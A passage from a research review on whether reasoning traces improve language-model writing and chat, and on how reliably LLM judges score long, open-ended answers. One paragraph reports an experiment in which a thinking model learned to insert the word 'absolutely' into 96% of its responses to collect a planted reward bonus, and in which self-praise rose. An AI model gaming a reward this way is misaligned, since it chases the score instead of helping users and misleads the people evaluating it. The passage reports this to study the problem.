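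*Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) shows that an outline does not determine the quality of the story written from it. GPT-4.1 received the same outlines in two conditions. In one, it expanded the outline directly into a story. In the other, it first wrote accounts of events from the characters' points of view and drew on them for the final version. Readers tended to prefer the second kind of story, although some praised the plain version for cleaner sentences and better pacing. But the characters' accounts are intermediate text, much like a reasoning trace, so this result is not evidence that only a larger answering model could have improved the stories.

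A trace can also contain draft sentences, which a model can improve before it writes the answer. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find weak phrases in a draft, rewrite them and assemble a new version. A separate reward model, trained on professional writers' edits, then chose the best of 20 versions. Nine professional writers ranked the results from 1 (best) to 3. The chosen version averaged 1.58, compared with 2.09 for a randomly selected edited version and 2.26 for the first draft.

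Most of the improvement came from choosing well between versions, and ordinary models were poor at this. When Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether models could pick which of two texts people had preferred, GPT-4o was right 41% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 46%, o1 52% and o3 64%. Guessing would score 50%, and the specialized reward model reached 74%. A model that can't distinguish good prose from bad will gain little from drafting in its reasoning trace. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may judge prose better.

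Learning to plan a text does not by itself teach a model to use a language well. *COIG-Writer* (2025) trained models on Chinese creative texts together with the thought processes behind them. The models wrote better in Chinese, but the gain was stable only when the training data included about twelve general samples for each creative one. In English, the model trained without the creative data won the most comparisons.

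Good wording matters less for the legal memo, but recalling details correctly can be decisive. If the trace mentions "the usual notice period" without giving its length, the answering model has to recall it, and a weaker model may make one up.

### Swapping the models

Claim C has no independent direct test. Such a test would pair different thinkers with different answerers, as Cheng and colleagues and Khalafyan did on formal tasks, but would use open-ended prompts and have judges compare the answers. Li, Pang and Yu, who proposed the claim, did this with three sizes of one model. No other published study appears to have done it on the common benchmarks for chat and writing, such as WildBench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and WritingBench.

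The short-story chains come closest, because their first drafts cover all four combinations of human or AI planner and human or AI writer. When people wrote from GPT-4 Turbo's plans, readers rated the drafts close to all-human ones. GPT-4 Turbo's later revisions raised these ratings towards the AI level. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote from human plans, ratings did not change reliably between the draft and the final version, which scored close to the all-AI stories. Ratings therefore seem to depend more on the writer than on the planner, as claim C predicts.

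This swap was between people and one fairly old model, not between weak and strong models. The stories were also very short. Li, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for 100 to 200 words per stage, while a human plan had to be at least 60 words. The human writers were paid participants with a 20-minute limit, so the result may not extend to skilled authors.

Chakrabarty and colleagues instead gave models the content and tested how well they wrote it up. For each of 50 literary passages, they prepared a short prompt averaging 30 words and a detailed one of 150 to 200 words, often half to three-quarters as long as the passage. The detailed prompt supplies much of the plan, so any remaining gap between the models and expert authors should come mainly from the writing.

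| Median quality score (1–10) | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 4.8 to 6.6 | About 7.0 for the newest |
| Students on creative writing degrees | – | 8.6 |
| Award-winning authors (original passages) | 8.9 | 8.9 |

With the detailed prompt, the newest models (GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) still scored about 1.6 points below students who had worked from the same content. This suggests that most of the gap between these models and skilled writers comes from turning content into prose.

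However, the scores came from a reward model that may have learned to recognize human writing as well as good writing. To prepare it for this experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors to its training data, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by students, each scored 7.5. The five authors also appear in the collection from which the test passages came. An earlier version of the reward model scored the human text higher in 99.8% of pairs in one set of human-AI pairs, but agreed with experts on only 67% of pairs of human texts. Part of the 1.6-point gap could therefore reflect who wrote the text rather than its quality.

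### Good outlines and good texts

If plans strongly affected the quality of long texts, systems that make better outlines should also produce better texts. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) compared seven methods using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Four build an explicit outline. The other three are a direct request, a step-by-step prompt, and a draft that the model revises. Song scored the outlines separately from the texts and used two sets of criteria for the texts, HANNA and WriteJudge.

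| | Outline (1–5) | Text, HANNA (0–10) | Text, WriteJudge (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperWriter | 4.36 | 6.50 | 6.61 |
| CogWriter | 3.65 | 5.69 | 6.00 |
| Dome | 3.59 | 5.57 | 6.08 |
| StoryWriter | 3.55 | 5.74 | 6.19 |
| Self-revision | 3.03 | 5.50 | 6.06 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 2.95 | 5.93 | 6.17 |
| Direct request | 2.76 | 6.07 | 6.70 |

The direct request had the lowest outline score, as expected for a method without a planning stage, but its texts ranked first on one set of criteria and second on the other. Three of the four outlining methods did worse than the direct request on both. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between the outline score and the text score is 0 for HANNA and −0.29 for WriteJudge. Song reports moderate positive correlations of about 0.45 to 0.58, but for the narrower measures of outline faithfulness and text relevance and coherence.

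These results suggest a small thinker effect, but they are too noisy to establish one. Each text score averages nine evaluations, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 2.0, so most differences between methods could be due to chance. The same model wrote and judged the texts. Song also had the methods extract outlines from existing texts instead of planning new ones, and ran some methods with parts disabled.

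A better outline may not lead to a better text if the writer doesn't follow it. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a 14B model trained to plan a whole book, then plan its chapters, then write the text. First chapters scored 39.2% for following the book plan in original stories and 31.1% in fan fiction. Chapters followed their own plans more closely, but the score fell from 73.1% for the first chapter to 50.8% for the last one tested. A small thinker effect could thus reflect an answerer that ignores much of the plan, and the effect might grow with an answerer that follows instructions better.

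### Whether a larger writer writes better

Claim C also requires the answering model to have a substantial effect on the result. *LongEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave different models the same plans for 166 research papers, blog posts and encyclopedia articles, so differences in the results came from the models writing the texts. A 72B Qwen model had made the plans by summarizing each section of the human-written originals in four or five sentences. The 72B Qwen model had the highest overall score, and larger models generally did better, but LongWriter, a small model with special training on long texts, performed comparably. The scores mainly reflect whether a text follows its plan, has the right length and avoids repetition, and are a weaker measure of how enjoyable it is to read.

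Training also mattered more than size in *Writer-R1* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to improve models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On WritingBench, their scores rose by 0.182 and 0.158, to 0.863 and 0.871, the highest in the comparison. The larger model led the smaller by about 0.03 before this training and by less than 0.01 after it. Similarly, in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), an 8B model trained to think before it replied beat open models about ten times its size at chat and creative writing.

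Zierstek and colleagues report that their 14B model, trained on about 6,000 public-domain books, beat GPT-5.5 on all seven of their measures of a first chapter and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. It left an important mystery unresolved at the end of 32.2% of its chapters, compared with under 8% for each of the other two models. The company that built the model chose these measures, which concern how a story develops more than the quality of its sentences. The model also writes its own plans, so its advantage may come partly from better planning.

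All of this fits claim C, since capacity covers training as well as size. It counts against the narrower idea that the quality of an open-ended answer depends mainly on how many parameters the model has. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), which tested ten models on filling in missing parts of stories, also found that larger models did not always do better. But prompting for particular kinds of reasoning helped only marginally, and counterfactual reasoning made the stories worse.

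In *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025), creativity did not rise steadily with model size, but Qwen3-8B scored significantly higher on every measure of creativity with thinking on than with it off. Since the number of parameters was the same in both cases, a small model's creative work can depend on its reasoning trace. The benefit may shrink in stronger models, since Zhang and colleagues found that thinking barely changed the full R1's average score on WildBench.

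## Whether training and scoring produce the difference

If thinking barely improves a story's score, stories may not need much reasoning, but training or scoring could also explain the result. Developers have trained models to reason mainly on problems with checkable answers, so the models may never have learned to write a useful reasoning trace for a letter or a story. Or the traces may improve such texts in ways that judges miss. If training or scoring is the cause, changing it could shrink the difference between formal and open-ended tasks, even if the tasks stay the same.

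### Training a model to think before it chats

The first explanation predicts that thinking will help more on open-ended tasks once a model has practised on them. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* tests this with small Llama and Qwen models. They first imitated about 6,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with a simulated trace. They then went through reinforcement learning on about 7,500 real user requests. For each request $x$, the model wrote a trace $z$ and a response $y$, and training adjusted the model $\pi$ to maximize

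$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the score from a reward model trained on human preferences to rate responses. The score doesn't depend on the trace $z$, so a trace can raise it only by improving the response.

Each thinking model had a counterpart trained with the same requests, responses and reward but no traces, so extra chat training cannot explain any difference between the two. Each chat score below is an average over three benchmarks (WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2), and the creative writing scores are ratings of story chapters from 0 to 100. "Instruct" marks a model that its developer had already trained as an assistant.

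| After training | Chat, no thinking | Chat, thinking | Creative writing, no thinking | Creative writing, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 35.4 | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 34.7 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 | 72.6 | 75.6 |

Thinking added 3 to 8 points on chat. On creative writing, its effect ranged from a 3-point loss to a 5-point gain.

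In the same four pairs, thinking helped with chat but not with mathematics, which reverses the usual pattern. It changed their MATH-500 scores by between −5.4 and +0.6 points. This comparison understates how much reasoning helps with mathematics, because the models without a trace could still write out steps in their answers. Even so, claim A evidently reflects, at least in part, how developers have trained most models rather than a fixed property of the tasks.

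The paper's most striking comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of traces. The paper reports that the thinking models lead four models trained to reason on mathematics by 10 to 25 points on average across chat and creative writing, though gaps between individual pairs in its table run from 5 to 46 points. The four thinking models average 47.9 and the mathematical reasoners 22.8. But the twins without thinking average 43.3, and each of them beats the best mathematical reasoner. About 21 of the 25 points therefore remain without a trace, and most of the lead comes from training on ordinary requests.

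Another experiment in the paper started from the same two Llama models, one with traces and one without, and changed only the subject of the reinforcement learning. The table shows the reasoning gain, which is the score of the model with traces minus the score of the model without them.

| Subject of the reinforcement learning | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | +2.9 | +9.0 | +5.8 |
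| Chat | +5.6 | +4.9 | +0.6 |
| Half chat, half mathematics | +2.4 | +4.4 | +2.6 |
| Mathematics | +3.2 | +5.6 | +3.2 |

The chat gains in the last row are 3.2 and 5.6 points, which suggests that mathematical training does not make traces useless for conversation. Chat training produced a larger gain on only one of the two chat benchmarks. However, every thinking model in the table had already been briefly trained to imitate traces for general requests, and that may matter more than the subject of the later training.

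Asking a model to think doesn't have the same effect if it hasn't been trained to think before responding. Telling Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan its response first lowered its score from 42.0 to 21.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 16.3 to −14.5 on WildBench.

A thinking model might also be better at getting high scores from the reward model than at helping the user. To test this, the researchers added a bonus for any response that contained the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, 96% of the thinking model's responses contained it, compared with 19% for the matching model without thinking, although the second model caught up by step 100. In the ordinary runs, the share of responses that praised themselves rose by 22 percentage points with thinking and 11 without. Response length grew equally in both, so it can't explain the gain from thinking.

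The researchers also ranked answers to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written them. The thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B beat the non-thinking version 62% of the time. If the two were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 6% of the time.

The twins show that learning to write traces helps, but not how much a trace's content matters. One could measure this by giving a trained model filler or a weaker model's trace before it answers. He et al. did this with filler for mathematics. Using a weaker model's trace would also measure the thinker effect, which claim C is about.

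### Checking a draft inside the trace

Training may also affect what a model does in its trace. In *R²-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first measured the gain from ordinary thinking. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 71.2 to 71.8 on WritingBench and from 71.9 to 72.2 on HelloBench, another writing benchmark, but from 20.9 to 67.3 on AIME 2025, a math test.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that models still reason in the visible answer when thinking is off, including outside mathematics, so these small gains on writing may be slight underestimates. A different training recipe cut the average MATH-500 answer with thinking off from 1,085 tokens to 585 without reducing accuracy, so a baseline with less visible reasoning is possible.

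Liu and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the steps in the traces. On mathematics, the models often verified results and backtracked from mistakes, which helped them reach correct answers. On writing, they mostly divided the task into parts and rarely checked anything. This fits the first explanation, but the same pattern would also appear if a story contained little to check.

To separate these possibilities, Liu and colleagues trained models to check their drafts. One model drafts a text, and a judge model criticizes it according to criteria for that request. The first model rewrites the criticism as first-person reasoning, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that", and revises the draft. The system keeps only revisions that raise the judge's score. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 3,000 of the resulting examples, then used reinforcement learning to train it on 5,000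 requests.

In the final version, part of the reward depends on the trace. Each reflection earns +1 if it identifies a real problem, proposes a suitable fix and leads to that change in the final text. Otherwise it earns −1.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 71.8 |
| Imitating the final texts only | 76.7 |
| Imitating a 30B model's ordinary traces and texts | 78.8 |
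| Imitating the traces with checks and the final texts | 80.7 |
| Ordinary traces, then reinforcement learning | 80.2 |
| Traces with checks, then reinforcement learning | 82.2 |
| The same, with a reward for good reflections | 83.8 |

The control in the second row, imitating good texts without their traces, added 4.9 points, more than half of the 8.9 gained by imitating both. Including the traces added the other 4.0. Imitating traces with checks gained 1.9 points more than imitating the 30B model's ordinary traces, but the two sets also came with different texts, so the checks may not account for the whole difference.

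Adding traces to the training examples gained 4.0 points, much more than the 0.6 points gained by turning thinking on before this training. This supports the first explanation, but the two gains measure the effects of different changes. Turning thinking off in the finished model would show whether its better texts depend on the trace or whether the examples taught it to write better directly.

The scoring may also favour this method, because WritingBench has a judge rate each text by criteria specific to the request, and the training used criteria of the same kind. Among the revisions that helped on WritingBench, about 70% improved qualities such as clarity, depth and completeness, and 20% corrected facts or logic. On research reports, 35% corrected facts or logic. Checking therefore seems more likely to find definite errors in texts that depend on source material.

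### Finding a trace for a finished text

Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, avoid judges during training by starting from texts that are already good. These include popular stories from Reddit and classic literature. For each request $x$ and finished text $y$, they search for the trace that makes the text easiest to predict:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z}\ \text{PPL}(y \mid x, z)$$

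PPL stands for perplexity, which Gurung and Lapata also used to reward plans for novels. A 32B Qwen model writes a first trace, then proposes new versions of one segment at a time. The search keeps whichever version gives the lowest perplexity. The model sees the finished text while it rewrites the trace, so it is instructed not to copy.

Wang and colleagues trained an 8B Qwen base model on 20,000 of these examples and about 17,000 others, most of them about mathematics, code and science. The scores below are averages over WritingBench's six subject areas.

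| Training examples | WritingBench average |
|---|---|
| All, with refined traces | 71.8 |
| All, with the first, unrefined traces | 68.0 |
| Without the 20,000 writing examples | 62.7 |

Dropping the writing examples lowers the score by 9 points, but it removes both the good texts and their traces. The middle row is more informative about the traces because the requests and texts stay the same. The score was 3.8 points higher with better traces, so the quality of the reasoning in the training data affects the writing. Training a model on the same texts without traces would show how much the traces contribute in total.

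Without phrases such as "hmm" and "wait" in the traces, the average score fell by 2.5 points. Most of the drop came from literature and the arts, where the score fell from 70.6 to 62.0.

This method may still not beat a developer's usual training. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, an 8B model trained this way scored 73.1, and the ordinary Qwen3-8B scored 71.8.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a thinking and a non-thinking version of Qwen3-4B on an open-ended task, writing research plans, with another model grading the plans. The two versions performed about equally well, although thinking took more than twice the computation. The paper suggests that the thinking version was limited by Qwen3's earlier training, which emphasized mathematics and code. If so, rewarding good plans did not overcome that limitation, at least in a small model.

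### How a judge's mistakes shrink a gain

An exact-match score counts the answers that match a key. Each correct answer adds the same amount, and software rarely marks one wrong. When a judge compares two models' answers, each model's win rate depends on the other's answers, and 50% means that neither model is better. The judge can also prefer the worse answer.

Suppose a model's answer is truly better than its rival's in a share $w$ of comparisons, and the judge picks the better answer with probability $a$. The measured win rate is then

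$$\hat{w} = a\,w + (1-a)(1-w)$$

which gives

$$\hat{w} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a-1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

In an invented example, a thinking model writes the better answer in 70 of 100 comparisons, and the judge picks the better answer 65% of the time. On average, the judge credits the model with a win in 45.5 of the 70 comparisons where its answer is better and in 10.5 of the 30 where it is worse. The model's measured win rate is therefore 56%, which is 6 points above an even result instead of 20.

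| Judge's accuracy | Measured win rate when the true rate is 70% | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.0% | 25 |
| 90% | 66.0% | 40 |
| 73% | 59.2% | 120 |
| 65% | 56.0% | 280 |
| 54% | 51.6% | 3,900 |

The last column gives the approximate number of comparisons needed to put the measured rate two standard errors above 50%. Many studies of writing use far fewer than 280 comparisons.

Errors of this kind could make claim A look true when it is false, because they shrink measured gains on open-ended tasks but don't affect exact-match scores. They don't change claim C's ranking of the two roles if the judge is equally accurate in both cases, because the thinker effect and the answerer effect then shrink by the same factor.

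Scoring could produce that ranking only if judges noticed flaws in reasoning less often than flaws in writing. Suppose a better thinker and a better answerer each produce a true win rate of 70%. If the judge is right 55% of the time when the answers differ in reasoning and 75% when they differ in prose, the measured rates are 52% and 60%. The answerer then appears to matter five times as much as the thinker, because its measured rate is 10 points above 50% and the thinker's is 2 points above.

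### What judges and readers overlook

When answers are short, judges find most of the reasoning errors in them. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted a flaw in one of two explanations, each originally three to five sentences long. The flaw was a false fact, a reversed piece of logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. Most of the seven judges were over 90% accurate on most types of test.

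The judges' accuracy varied more by type of flaw on harder cases. On 245 comparisons that at least one judge had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89.7% of the time overall but only 59.2% of the time when the flaw was an omission. A poor reasoning trace could easily cause this type of flaw, as when a memo overlooks the amendment to the tenant's lease.

Long answers are harder to judge. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, collected expert judgements of texts averaging over 9,000 tokens. Across 32 combinations of judge model and instructions, mean agreement with the experts was 56%.

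In one of their tasks, the judges read analyses averaging about 3,000 tokens and decided whether the final answer was correct. They were right 55% of the time without a reference answer and 82% with one. The best judge without a reference, GPT-5.2, reached 71%. The analyses were the same in both cases, so much of the reliability of scores on formal tasks comes from the answer key rather than from a judge's ability to follow the reasoning.

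Judges tend to err by being lenient:

- In *LogicGraph* (2026), a model left out the rule that connected two facts to its conclusion. A formal checker rejected the step, but model judges accepted it, apparently filling in the missing rule themselves.
- *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined 64 misjudged solutions by students. In 26 of them, the main problem was how the judge weighed an error, often by giving undeserved partial credit. In another 20, the judge was too forgiving of gaps in the logic.
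- In *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65% of the errors by the three best small judges consisted of accepting a wrong answer.

These examples come from logic and mathematics, but the same leniency could let a badly reasoned letter of advice score well. The closest evidence is a legal study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), in which models took a Polish qualifying examination for members of a national appeal body. Their answers averaged 72% for factual correctness but under 40% for legal reasoning. Human examiners warned that one text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and the grades a model gave differed substantially from theirs.

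Judges do much better when someone divides a long answer into single claims. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a model judge checked individual facts from long answers and was right 94% of the time. This suggests that judges often fail to find the decisive claim in a long text, even if they could assess it on its own. But checking facts one by one can't reveal a fact that the answer left out.

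People also overlook errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same summaries. On one set, the overlap between their markings was only 0.20, where 1 means identical markings. The overlap between Google's Gemma 3 and either group was at most 0.07.

Averaging several human ratings reduces this noise, but adding more model judges may not, because they can all make the same error. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases that a specialized judging model had confidently gotten wrong. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would be expected.

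### Length, polish and order

A judge's random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%, but a bias can push it either way. If thinking makes answers longer and the judge tends to pick longer answers, the measured gain from thinking may be too large.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired Reddit stories written for the same prompt. The more popular story was also the longer one in 65% of pairs, and a reward model trained on such pairs learned to prefer the longer story in most cases. After they balanced the lengths, the best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with readers 73% of the time, compared with 78% for their best trained reward models and 56 to 60% for small open models.

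*Beyond Correctness* (2025) also removed texts with clear errors, so that its 1,800 pairs differed mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect. Ready-made judges then agreed with expert readers only 53.9% of the time. Reward models that output a single score averaged 52.7%. (That average is approximate, because the English results for two of the four models are identical in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying mistake.)

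One of these reward models scored 53.1% in English and 52.0% in Chinese. It belongs to the Skywork family, which also supplied the reward in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. Training with a reward this insensitive to style can still lead a model to answer fully and avoid mistakes, but it can hardly lead the model to use its trace to write a more original story. This may be why thinking improved chat more than creative writing.

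Judges don't reliably improve when they reason first. The best reward model in *Beyond Correctness* wrote its reasoning before each verdict and reached 81.8% in English. But a reward model that Fein and colleagues trained to do this had an accuracy of 72%, compared with 78% for their best models without reasoning. Among the judges that Chen, Dong and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B averaged 53% with thinking and 58% without.

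The order of the answers also affects the verdict. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 46% of pairs. Averaging both orders leaves accuracy on those pairs at chance, so GPT-5.2 could reach only 77% overall even if all its other verdicts were right. A consistent judge can also be inaccurate. Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself on just 10.6% of pairs but agreed with the experts only 56% of the time.

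In their clearest example of a judge misled by surface features, the question was about simulating an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. One response was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, the main difficulty. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

### Differences that judges do detect

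Models' writing scores differ widely, which would not happen if judges were too unreliable to measure writing at all. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists WritingBench scores from 44.6 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 85.3 for OpenAI's o3. Within the Qwen2.5 family, which answers without a separate reasoning trace, the score rises from 44.6 at 1.5B to 57.0 at 7B and 65.3 at 72B.

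The benchmark that showed a gain of 0.6 points from thinking in Qwen3-8B also shows a difference of about 21 points between a small and a large answering model. This is strong evidence against the idea that noise alone hides the value of reasoning, since noise should have hidden the effect of size as well. The comparison isn't quite fair, because making a model 48 times larger is a much bigger change than adding a reasoning trace. Ren and colleagues also report a score of 81.5 for a thinking version of Qwen3-235B and 73.6 for the ordinary version, although the two may differ in more than thinking.

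Judges can also recognize some omissions. Ren and colleagues took requests with five requirements and produced five answers to each by dropping from zero to four of the requirements. A 72B Qwen judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with the intended order, compared with 0.96 for people's rankings. The judge had the full request, which listed what to look for. A tenant who asks about leaving early doesn't mention the amendment, so a judge has to find that omission without help.

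In *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026), a model ranked long answers from different models, and people agreed with over 85% of its rankings. Most disagreements concerned answers that differed only in minor details or emphasis. This suggests that model judges are fairly reliable when the answers differ clearly.

None of this rules out selective blindness, since small models may write obviously worse prose. Stories with planning problems provide better evidence. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 story tasks in two ways. The models either received all the requirements at once or received them over five to nine turns, revising the story each time. When the requirements came gradually, the models had to start writing before they knew, for example, how the story should end.

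Model judges rated the structure of the final stories 3.23 out of 5 when the writing models knew everything in advance and 2.76 when they didn't. People who read 50 of the pairs rated them 3.51 and 2.99 on average. The judges therefore detected the effect of poor planning and estimated its size about as readers did. The difference was about half as large among pairs of stories that met the same share of the requirements.

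Individual verdicts were much less reliable than these averages. The three readers hardly agreed with one another, with a reliability of 0.20 for structure and 0.04 for originality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In a separate set of 30 pairs, a model judge and a reader agreed on which story followed the instructions better in 63% of cases, but on which was better written in only 40%. (They could also call a tie, so guessing would score below 50%.)

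These were short stories, and losing track of a plot is easier to notice than a wrong inference in a long report. The planted-error method of Li and colleagues could directly test whether judges miss reasoning errors more often than bad prose if someone extended it to long answers. One copy of a legal memo would omit the amendment, and another would contain clumsy sentences. Experts would first confirm that the two flaws were equally serious. If judges caught the clumsy sentences much more often, existing scores would understate the thinker effect.
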